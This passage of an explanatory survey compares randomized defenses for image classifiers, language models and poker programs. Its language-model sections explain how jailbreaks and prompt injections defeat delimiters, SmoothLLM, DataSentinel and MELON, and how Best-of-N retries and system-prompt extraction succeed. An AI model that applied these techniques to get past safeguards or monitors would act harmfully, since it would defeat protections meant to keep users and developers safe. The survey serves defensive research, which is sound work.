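| BaRT | None | 88 |
| BaRT | Gradients from imitation networks | 52 |
| BaRT | Gradients that ignore the transformations | 36 |
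| BaRT | Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25 |
| Tuned version | None | 89 |
| Tuned version | Standard averaging attack | 71 |
| Tuned version | Improved averaging attack | 6 |

Even an attack that ignored the transformations worked better than one that imitated them. Against the tuned version of the defense, the standard attack failed because the gradients varied so much between random draws. The improved attack used a different measure of success and a different method of taking steps, which reduced accuracy below the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

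The 6 percent figure is for the tuned version, not BaRT itself. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a result of 29 percent for BaRT on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for it, and counts BaRT among the few defenses that still showed some robustness. However, Sitawarin and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, even random transformations combined with adversarial training did worse than a fixed model with adversarial training.

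### Switching between models

Some researchers named their defenses after moving target defense. In *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017), the defender trains several networks for the same task and picks one at random for each image. The defender sets the probabilities by solving a Stackelberg game, as when choosing platforms.

Sengupta and colleagues trained three types of network to read handwritten digits and built a one-step attack against each. The table shows how often each attack fooled each network.

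| Attack built on | Convolutional network fooled (%) | Perceptron fooled (%) | Recurrent network fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88 | 64 | 64 |
| Perceptron | 52 | 98 | 76 |
| Recurrent network | 25 | 62 | 90 |

If each attack had worked only on its own network, the best mixture would have limited the attacker's success rate to about 31 percent. But the attacks transferred between networks, so the best mixture limited it to about 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for the best single network. That mixture uses the recurrent network two-thirds of the time and the perceptron 6 percent of the time. If all three networks were chosen equally often, the attacker would succeed about 76 percent of the time.

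The defense did better on ImageNet with six networks. The attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that makes a given network misclassify almost any image it is added to. Under attack, the best single network had 22 percent accuracy, and the best mixture of networks had 42 percent.

These results may overstate how well the defense works, because every attack targeted one network. An attacker can also average the gradients of all the networks, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over transformations, and look for a change to the image that fools them all. Sengupta and colleagues didn't test this. The game guarantees protection only against the attacks in its table, so it doesn't cover an averaged attack unless that attack is added as another row.

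Switching can also increase errors if the networks differ in strength. After adversarial training, the convolutional network alone misclassified 20 percent of images under the worst attack. Choosing among the three networks with equal probability would raise that to 23 percent. By the researchers' figures, the best mixture would lower it to about 16 percent, although their text reports about 24 percent for MTDeep. One of the attacks behind these figures used only 20 test images.

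### Training models to fail differently

Model switching would protect better if different networks made different mistakes. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with a score called differential immunity, which runs from 0 to 1. For each attack, they compare how often it fools the most and the least vulnerable network, and the system's score is the lowest result across all attacks. The three digit-reading networks scored only 0.29, even though they had different architectures. The researchers also cite earlier work in which training networks on separate parts of the data didn't seem to stop attacks from transferring between them.

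Morphence, a defense from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, generates its models by adding random noise to copies of a single base model's weights, then retraining each copy on differently shifted or rotated images (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, *Morphence-2.0*, 2022). Some copies also undergo adversarial training. In the experiments, the system used a pool of ten copies and replaced the pool after 1,000 queries.

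Morphence returns the answer of its most confident model rather than choosing a model at random. The second version first sends unusual-looking images to the adversarially trained copies.

On CIFAR-10, this system kept 45 percent accuracy against a strong iterative attack that reduced an adversarially trained fixed model to 1 percent. But the researchers built the attack on the base model, which never answers queries, so the 45 percent figure measures how poorly the attack transferred from that model to the pool. It doesn't measure how well the pool would resist an attack built on the pool itself.

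Amich and colleagues also tested whether replacing the pool makes old attacks useless. They built adversarial images by querying the first pool and submitted them to the next four. For handwritten digits, 87 percent of the images that had worked no longer did. For CIFAR-10, only 21 percent stopped working and 79 percent still fooled the new pools. If the images succeed independently of one another, an attacker who has saved three of them can expect at least one to work on a new pool with probability

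1 − 0.21^3 ≈ 0.99.

The table shows what share of the adversarial images that fooled one model in the pool also fooled a second, when the models were trained without adversarial training. Retraining on different images reduced this transfer only slightly.

| Images and attack | Same training images (%) | Different training images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one-step attack | 88 | 80 |
| Digits, repeated queries | 52 | 40 |
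| CIFAR-10, one-step attack | 95 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, repeated queries | 84 | 78 |

Adding more noise to the weights generally made the models differ more, but eventually reduced their accuracy. Adversarial training reduced transfer most when only some of the models received it, because giving it to all of them made them more alike again.

### An attacker who can retry

Fresh randomness on each attempt gives an attacker more chances to succeed, as in the game with k variants. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

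Suppose an attacker has 100 adversarial images and a randomized classifier gets each one right 90 percent of the time. After ten tries with each image, the classifier will have been right every time on only about 35 of them, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. A fixed classifier with the same accuracy gets 90 of the 100 right, and it gives the same answers however often the attacker resubmits the images. Retrying matters most when queries are easy to make and one success is enough, as when someone wants to get a single malicious file past a filter.

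Fixing the randomness removes this advantage but might also make the classifier easier to attack. Lucas and colleagues tested this by comparing three randomized defenses with versions that use the same random numbers for every query. All three defenses add noise to an image, and two then use a neural network to remove the noise.

The fixed version of the first defense, which takes a vote over several noisy copies of an image, was as robust as the random one once it used about five copies. The fixed and random versions of the second defense also gave nearly identical results. For the third, DiffPure, the fixed version had 67 percent accuracy under attack and the random one had 88 percent. But alternating between two noise patterns gave 83 percent, and three patterns matched the fully random version. Most of DiffPure's robustness therefore came from the cleaning step, and very little randomness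 was enough to provide the rest.

Randomness also makes a defense harder to evaluate. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example near the image, or the noise may have kept the search from finding one. Attacks that use only the model's answers can normally help distinguish these cases, but randomness weakens them too. The resulting error can be large. A better search reduced the measured accuracy of the tuned transformation defense from 71 to 6 percent.

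*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that a defense can pass the usual checks and still rely on hidden gradients. One of these checks is whether attacks that use the gradient do better than attacks that don't.

Lucas and colleagues propose a search that reveals whether gradient attacks are missing adversarial examples. It tests a grid of points in a small slice of the possible changes to an image. On one defense that hides its gradients, a single gradient search found 63 percent of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid search found 95 percent. Because the grid search works only on fixed classifiers, Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness where possible and otherwise to publish a fixed version for testing.

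This seems to contradict Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), who write in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* that a moving target defense loses its advantage if attackers can predict its movements. Both can be right, because an attacker has to know the result of the draw to find a machine's current address, but not to use an image that works for most draws. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness can hinder attackers who can't see the model and have to learn from its answers.

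### A guarantee without a secret

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove that small changes to an image can't change the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts with any classifier that works well on noisy images. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

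Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the second most common. No attacker can change the smoothed classifier's answer without moving the image by at least

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

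The formula measures distance by squaring the change in each color value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with color values scaled from 0 to 1.

The guarantee holds because moving an image a short way changes its cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, moving it by a distance d reduces the probability of the top label to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.5 can reduce the top label's share from 99 percent to no less than 91 percent. A move of 1.16 could leave the top two labels tied at 50 percent, so the guarantee ends there.

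The attacker can know the network, the amount of noise and the formula, because the probabilities pA and pB are fixed properties of the image and the network. In principle, the smoothed classifier is deterministic. Only the estimates of pA and pB vary, because the defender has to calculate them from a sample.

The noise sample must still be independent of the image. Lucas and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the defender always uses the same noise and the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then design the image around that noise. The defender must therefore draw the noise after receiving the image, but has no secret to keep over time. But in their experiments, knowing the noise hardly helped the attacker once the vote included at least five copies.

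### The limits of smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet photos at a distance of 0.5, meaning that the classifier labeled them correctly and no change smaller than that could alter the label. At the time, no other method could give such guarantees on ImageNet.

These distances are small. On an image with 150,528 color values, spreading a distance of 1.16 evenly changes each value by

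1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003,

which is less than one level out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels, as many of the attacks above may do, amounts to a distance of about 12, ten times the guaranteed one.

Adding more noise doesn't necessarily increase the distance, because heavier noise makes images harder to recognize. In the example, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 helps only if pA stays above about 0.88 (with pB equal to 1 − pA).

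Certifying an image also takes many runs of the network. To be 99.9 percent sure that pA is at least 0.99, the defender needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. With only 100 such copies, the defender can be 99.9 percent sure that pA is at least 0.93, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.75.

The shape of the noise also limits the guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this kind of noise protects equally in all directions, and that researchers have developed other kinds for other types of change. A slight rotation may change many pixels by a large amount, putting the image outside the guaranteed distance. Text needs different methods, such as randomly changing a prompt's characters.

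A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same procedure to adversarial images and measures how much each image can change while the smoothed classifier is still certain to give it the wrong label.

### Where these defenses stand

The results above are mostly from 2017 to 2023, and later work has not changed the general picture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) write that simple variants of known attacks still regularly defeat published defenses against adversarial examples. They argue that a defense that an attacker can break with only a few days of computing shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption does. By that standard, the year of computing behind BaRT's original tests is weak evidence of its security, especially since a better attack did not require better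 hardware.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) also applies model switching, in this case to models that detect false measurements in an electricity grid. The design runs a pool of models and periodically updates it to make attackers' knowledge of the old models useless. How well this works depends on how many old attacks transfer to the new pool. In Morphence's CIFAR-10 test, about four in five did.

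## Randomized defenses for language models

Randomizing an image classifier often fails as a defense because a single change to an image fools it on most of the random draws. Language models have a similar weakness, since they can follow a persuasive instruction no matter how the defender varies the text around it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, users try to make a model do something its developer forbids, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that the model reads for a user, such as an email with a request to forward the user's private files. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, because agents can send messages, delete files and take other actions through tools.

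A model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text. Nothing forces it to treat one part as commands and another as data. SQL injection exploits the same kind of weakness in database queries.

### Random delimiters

Developers often put untrusted text between fixed delimiters, such as curly brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the delimiters can begin the untrusted text with a closing bracket, so that the instructions after it seem to be outside the delimiters.

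In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) proposed Polymorphic Prompt Assembly (PPA), which picks a random pair of delimiters from a list for each request. It can also vary the wording of the instruction that explains them. The attacker may know the whole list but not which pair the system will draw.

Suppose the list has n pairs, a correct guess always succeeds, and an attack with a wrong guess succeeds with average probability p. The overall probability of success is then

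1/n + (1 − 1/n) × p.

With 100 pairs and p = 5 percent, this is 5.95 percent, of which only one percentage point comes from correct guesses. With a million pairs, the total would still be 5 percent.

The formula also shows that drawing the delimiter at random helps only if the attacker would otherwise have discovered a fixed one. In that case, drawing from 100 pairs reduces the attack's chance of success from 100 percent to 5.95 percent. If the attacker doesn't know the delimiter, the chance is about 5 percent with or without the draw.

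Wang and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce p. They tested 100 handmade pairs against strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model write variations on them, which yielded 84 pairs that let through at most 5 percent of attacks on average. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji always let through at least 10 percent. An emoji drawn from a long list is as hard to guess as a row of symbols, so the difference must come from how clearly each marks a boundary for the model. The wording of the instruction mattered even more. Across five wordings, the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 ranged from 21 to 95 percent.

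In their main test, Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 known attacks five times each against an agent that summarizes text. The attacks succeeded 1.83 percent of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.92 percent with GPT-4, 4.28 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 percent with Llama 3.3. Role-playing attacks on Llama succeeded 33 percent of the time. PPA added 0.06 milliseconds per request. They left adaptive attacks for future work.

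### Random changes followed by a vote

Some jailbreaks use an automated search to find a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10 percent of such a string's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1 percent.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which answers are harmful, takes a majority vote and returns an answer that agrees with it. The only secret is the set of random changes, which SmoothLLM draws after the attacker has sent the prompt.

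Let α be the probability that one changed copy gets a safe answer. With an odd number of copies N, the vote comes out safe with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from (N + 1)/2 to N.

With five copies and α = 0.8, this is 0.94. With α = 0.2 it is 0.06, because voting reinforces whichever result is more likely for a single copy. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. A persuasive request in plain English doesn't fit this assumption, since a model can still understand it with a few typos.

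SmoothLLM cut the success rate of two attacks that use such strings to almost zero, and Robey and colleagues report that it also resisted a string search adapted to it. A broader test gave weaker results. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 20 attacks on newer models. Most of them rewrote the request, for example as a story or a piece of code. Attacks that search for a good prompt could query the defended system.

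| Models | Attack success without SmoothLLM (%) | With SmoothLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six hosted models | 26.5 | 22.8 |
| Five models with downloadable weights | 37.9 | 30.5 |

On the hosted models, SmoothLLM turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 6.7 percent of cases. Harmful answers still fell by 3.8 percentage points overall, so it must have prevented a harmful answer in about 10.5 percent of cases.

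### Random models and random settings

A defender can also randomize which model answers. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) describes a system that combines the outputs of several chatbots, so an attacker can't know which one will supply the answer. The system reduced attack success from 37.5 percent to zero and refusals from 50 percent to zero. But it also filtered out unsafe and unhelpful answers, so these figures don't show how much the random choice contributed.

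Chen, Guo and Yan (*FlexLLM*, 2024) randomized the settings that control how a model picks each word. One setting, the temperature, makes unlikely words more or less probable, and others limit the choice to the most probable words. The researchers tested combinations of settings against known jailbreaks to find safer combinations. For each request, the system drew one of these at random, along with one of several tested versions of the system prompt.

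They compared this with two simpler versions, one that used a random setting each time and one that always used the same setting. The table gives their results for each model, averaged over four attacks.

| Model | Random setting (%) | Fixed setting (%) | Full defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 49 | 51 | 15 |
| Vicuna | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Falcon | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Guanaco | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

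Random settings did about as well as a fixed one on every model except Falcon, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing safer settings and prompts, which a defender could do once and keep fixed. The figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which attack worked best against the full defense on Dolphin. The attackers also had no access to the defended model and developed their prompts on a substitute model.

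### Hidden test prompts

Other defenses hide a test from the attacker. DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, so the system rejects the text. In its designers' tests, DataSentinel missed almost no attacks.

MELON defends agents that use tools. It runs the agent normally and records its actions, then runs it again with the same material but replaces the user's request with a harmless one, such as a request for a summary. If the agent repeats one of those actions, the instruction for it probably came from the material, not the user. The attacker isn't supposed to know the replacement request.

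### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, including these two, against attackers who could adjust to them. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to propose better ones. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for higher scores. Another has a language model rewrite the most successful prompts. A third uses gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but the researchers found this unreliable for text. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

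| Defense | Result before adaptation | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% attack success | Above 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON, attacker doesn't know the defense | – | 76% |
| MELON, attacker knows the defense | – | 95% |

Spotlighting marks text with special delimiters so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted text. Human attackers beat it 265 times and beat MELON, another defense, 69 times. In a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every test. Hundreds of people took part, so the human result doesn't mean that a typical attacker would succeed.

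The attack on Data Sentinel didn't need the secret key. The defended model was supposed to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to detect spam. The injected text described spam detection as the main task and the sentiment of the text being judged as useful evidence for it. The model then detected spam with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as it would have without a defense.

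The attacker who knew how MELON worked added a condition to the injected text, which told the agent to carry out the instructions unless it was only summarizing the file. The agent then took the action in the first run but not in the second. The attacker had to know that the hidden request was for a summary, but did not need to know its exact wording. Even when the attacker did not know this, the search happened to find texts that worked only in the first run.

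### Why persuasion doesn't need the secret

An attacker who guesses a memory address wrongly usually crashes the program, but one who guesses a delimiter wrongly still gets readable text in front of the model. The model may follow that text if, for example, the text presents the malicious action as a step that company policy requires before the user's task. Nasr and colleagues found successful attacks of this kind.

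PPA uses its secret delimiter only to tell the model where the untrusted text begins and ends, so a persuasive instruction in that text can work with every delimiter on the list. SQLrand doesn't have this weakness, because a separate program rejects any database command that lacks a secret number, however the command is worded.

The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested didn't include PPA, SmoothLLM or the random choice of models or settings. The result for Spotlighting suggests that adaptive attacks could raise p in the PPA formula, but it doesn't show by how much. If p rose to 95 percent, even a list of 1,000 delimiters would barely help.

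*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar design with fixed delimiters. An automated attacker sent ten prompts per round to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt, and learned from the model's answers. The delimiter defense failed in round 84. One successful method was to bury the security instructions under large amounts of plausible text, which an attacker can do without knowing the delimiters.

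The closest evidence for SmoothLLM is the test by Hong and colleagues, in which attackers using search could query the defended system. Chen, Guo and Yan tested their random settings against attacks that look for the settings under which a model is most vulnerable. These attacks did no better than ordinary ones, as expected when the defender chooses the settings.

### The arithmetic of retries

If a defense blocks 98 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 succeeds with probability

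1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. To keep that chance below 1 percent over 100 attempts, the defense would have to block about 99.99 percent of them.

Retries also weaken the case for choosing among models at random. Suppose two models each let through 1 percent of attempts and a third lets through 10 percent. If a system always uses one of the better models, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of success within 100 attempts. Choosing among all three with equal probability raises the average rate to 4 percent and the attacker's chance to 98 percent.

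But attempts are often not independent. A model may almost always refuse one request and often answer another. Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 4 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent, but the expected share of requests that succeed within 100 attempts is

0.5 × (1 − 0.96^100) ≈ 0.49,

not 0.87. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each request's success probability as unknown and estimates how these probabilities are distributed. If the probabilities vary, using only the average overstates the effect of retries.

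Learning from earlier attempts has the opposite effect. In Deep and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the defenses that eventually failed scored close to zero for many rounds, then reached a critical leak within a single round. The low early success rate didn't predict how long a defense would last.

How well randomization protects a model also depends on the attacker's goal. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes succeeding at least once from succeeding every time. One success is enough for someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions, but someone building a service on a jailbroken model needs it to comply reliably. A prompt that works 30 percent of the time works five times in a row only about 0.2 percent of the time.

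### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that randomly shuffles letters, changes capitalization and alters characters in a harmful request before sending it to the model. The attacker repeats this with new random changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the number of tries reaches a limit, usually 10,000. SmoothLLM also changes characters at random, but it takes a vote across the model's responses, whereas this attack needs only one harmful answer to succeed.

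"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack on 159 harmful requests, with apparent successes checked by hand. With 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, the attack worked on 89 percent of the requests for GPT-4o and 78 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request worked 0.6 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hundred tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 in total and succeeded on about half the requests. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages don't describe current ones.

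The results for Claude show that requests differed greatly in difficulty. After 100 tries, the attack had succeeded on 41 percent of them. If every try on every request had the same chance of success, that chance would have been about 0.5 percent, and 10,000 tries would have succeeded on practically every request. In fact, the attack still had not succeeded on 22 percent of requests after 10,000 tries.

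Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with the curve

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side fell from about 0.89 after 100 tries to 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase roughly halved it. From the first 1,000 tries, they could predict the success rate after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average for text.

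Three of their other findings bear on randomized defenses:

- A text prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30 percent of the time, so many successes depended on a lucky draw.
- Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the model's own randomness, reduced the attack's success by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points for text. Randomness in the model thus helped the attacker, as Lucas and colleagues found with image classifiers.
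- Requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model were usually hard on the others too, so choosing a model at random adds less variety than the number of models suggests.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) extends the attack by also sampling several answers to each altered prompt, and finds that success doesn't follow a fixed power law. The shape of the success curve after many tries depends on the hardest requests in the test set, so a curve fitted to one set may not hold for another.

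The same paper shows how much automated judges can distort these results. People checked answers from one small model that the judges had marked as jailbreaks. Only 14 percent of those marked by a judge called Granite were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those marked by another judge. Retries make this problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers 63 percent of the time.

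### Learning from observed attacks

Some defenders train a model on known attacks before releasing it, but this did not stop adaptive attacks in tests by Nasr and colleagues. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, another defense trained on attack examples. Attacks also got past three of the four separate classifiers trained to detect them more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time.

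Unlike those defenses, which learned before the attack, a rapid-response defense keeps learning afterwards. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed using a few examples of a new jailbreak to block similar ones. A classifier that screens prompts suits this approach because the defender can update it without retraining the main model.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the defender reacts. If each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time and the defender blocks the method after five attempts, the attacker succeeds with probability

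1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10,

compared with 0.87 for 100 attempts. A limit on crashes protects ASLR in the same way. But a crash is easy to detect, while a failed jailbreak may look like an ordinary request. The attacker can also switch to a method that the updated classifier doesn't recognize. Some of the injections that fooled the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office notes, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless texts.

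In Deep and colleagues' experiments, only the attacker learned. The attacker tried about 830 prompts against the delimiter defense before the round in which it failed, and a defender monitoring these prompts could have learned from them. The experiments don't show whether an updated classifier would have stopped the prompt that worked.

### Checks outside the model

Deep and colleagues also tested an output filter, a short piece of ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. They attacked each defense with up to 500 rounds of ten prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and defender, with its built-in safety filters turned off.

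| Defense | Approximate number of prompts before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the input | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 490 |
| Fixed delimiters | 840 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 2,770 |
| Output filter | None in 5,000 |

The filter leaked nothing in three further runs of 5,000 prompts each. Without it, all the other defenses combined still allowed 23 small leaks in 5,000 prompts.

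However, the test favored the filter. The researchers detected leaks by looking for exact copies of the secrets or of phrases from the system prompt, and the filter makes almost the same check. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, both the test and the filter would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

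Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts doesn't have this gap. If a separate program holds a password and uses it on the model's behalf, the model can't reveal it. This protection, like sending database commands separately from visitors' data, doesn't depend on how an attacker words a request.

Ordinary code works best as a defense when the defender can state exactly what to forbid, and harmful advice is much harder to define than a password. Hong and colleagues tested a simple output filter that looked for forbidden phrases and signs of a refusal. It reduced attack success on hosted models from 26.5 to 2.7 percent but lowered the models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points.

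A check on the final answer also comes too late if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. The code has to check each action before it happens, for example by comparing an email's recipient with a list the user has approved.

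## Poker and Go programs

Games show more clearly than chatbots whether a static system must lose to an adaptive opponent, because the rules define what each side may do and who has won. Some poker programs with fixed strategies have held up against opponents who studied them. A Go program far stronger than any human lost almost every game to an opponent that had trained against it.

### Exploitability

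The exploitability of a fixed strategy is the most an opponent can win against it on average, beyond what the rules of the game already give that opponent. This measure assumes the opponent knows every probability in the strategy and has unlimited time to work out the best reply.

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 a game and picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to play paper every time, which wins half the games and loses a quarter. The program then loses an average of 25 cents a game, which is its exploitability. If it picks all three equally often, its exploitability is zero.

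Poker works similarly, but the players also have hidden cards. Suppose the pot is $100, and the program is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. It bets $100 with every winning hand and with half of its losing hands, so a third of its bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200 and gains an average of

1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = $0.

The opponent gains nothing on average by either calling or folding, so knowing how often the program bluffs doesn't help. If the program bluffed with every losing hand, half its bets would be bluffs, and the opponent would gain an average of $50 per call.

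The program can publish these probabilities, but it must hide each random choice. Suppose it flips a coin to decide whether to bluff with a losing hand, and the opponent can see the result. If the result is not to bluff, the opponent knows that any bet means a winning hand, and folds. If the result is to bluff, half the bets are bluffs, and the opponent gains $50 on average by calling.

### Cepheus

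Cepheus is a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed its strategy by having the program play against itself, as they describe in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. At each decision point, the program calculated how much better each possible action would have done, then gave more probability to the actions it should have chosen more often. The game has about 319 trillion decision points, and 200 computers needed 68.5 days to go through it 1,579 times.

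The researchers then calculated the best possible reply to the finished strategy. That reply wins an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand, or about one cent if the big blind is $10.

To show how little this is, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is 61.3 million hands, so the opponent's expected winnings are

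61.3 million × 0.000986 ≈ 60,500 big blinds.

But luck matters too. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the total has a standard deviation of

5 × √61.3 million ≈ 39,200 big blinds.

Over a lifetime of play, the perfect opponent's expected winnings are only about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the opponent has a 6 percent chance of being behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

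This figure covers every possible opponent, whereas tests of randomized classifiers and language models usually cover only the attacks that researchers tried. Winning matches doesn't show that a strategy is safe. Earlier poker programs beat one another by small margins, yet some were far more exploitable than others.

The researchers also put Cepheus on a website where visitors could inspect its strategy and play against it. Over two years, visitors played about 3.6 million hands and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Many were probably weak players, but even the best fifth of those who played at least 500 hands lost 87 thousandths per hand.

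### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet. The two-player version has about 10^161 decision points, too many to go through even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes Libratus, a program that first solved a simplified game with only some of the possible bet sizes. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand.

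Early in a hand, Libratus usually rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in its strategy, so it might respond to a bet of $101 as if it were $100. An adaptive opponent can look for bet sizes where this rounding causes costly mistakes. In a small version of poker, Brown and Sandholm found that a program that rounded bets this way had an exploitability of 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 119 for one that calculated a response to the exact bet.

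In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. Each night, it selected bet sizes that the professionals had often used in the first betting round and that were far from the sizes its strategy already covered. It calculated responses to them and added those that were ready by morning. This defense was adaptive because Libratus used its opponents' bets to choose which parts of its strategy to repair.

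Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill, then filled them with strategies meant to work against any opponent. It mostly did not exploit the professionals' habits. A program that changes its strategy to exploit an opponent can itself become exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a program can switch to paper against an opponent who always plays rock, but the opponent can then switch to scissors.

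Libratus also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so its opponents had to keep adjusting. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the match doesn't show how much of that margin came from the overnight repairs or the changing bet sizes.

### Pluribus and the limits of the guarantee

A strategy with zero exploitability is safe only in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. With more players, someone who calculates perfectly may still do badly. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of several people who each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Even spacing is ideal, but there are infinitely many ways to achieve it. If each person calculates a different one, they may end up close together.

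Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus plays six-player no-limit poker without such a guarantee. During a hand, it searches for a better strategy for the current situation, but it doesn't adjust to its opponents' habits. Before each decision it makes this way, it calculates how it would act with every hand it might hold, so that its bets reveal little about its actual cards.

Thirteen professionals played against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study one another's habits. Pluribus won by an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost by an average of 32 thousandths per hand. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* quotes Brown as saying that Pluribus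 wins even when professionals have time to observe its strategy and adapt.

This is weaker evidence than the calculation for Cepheus, because it covers only these players over a short period. Brown and Sandholm note that AI programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 also beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them with more experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods don't guarantee an unbeatable strategy.

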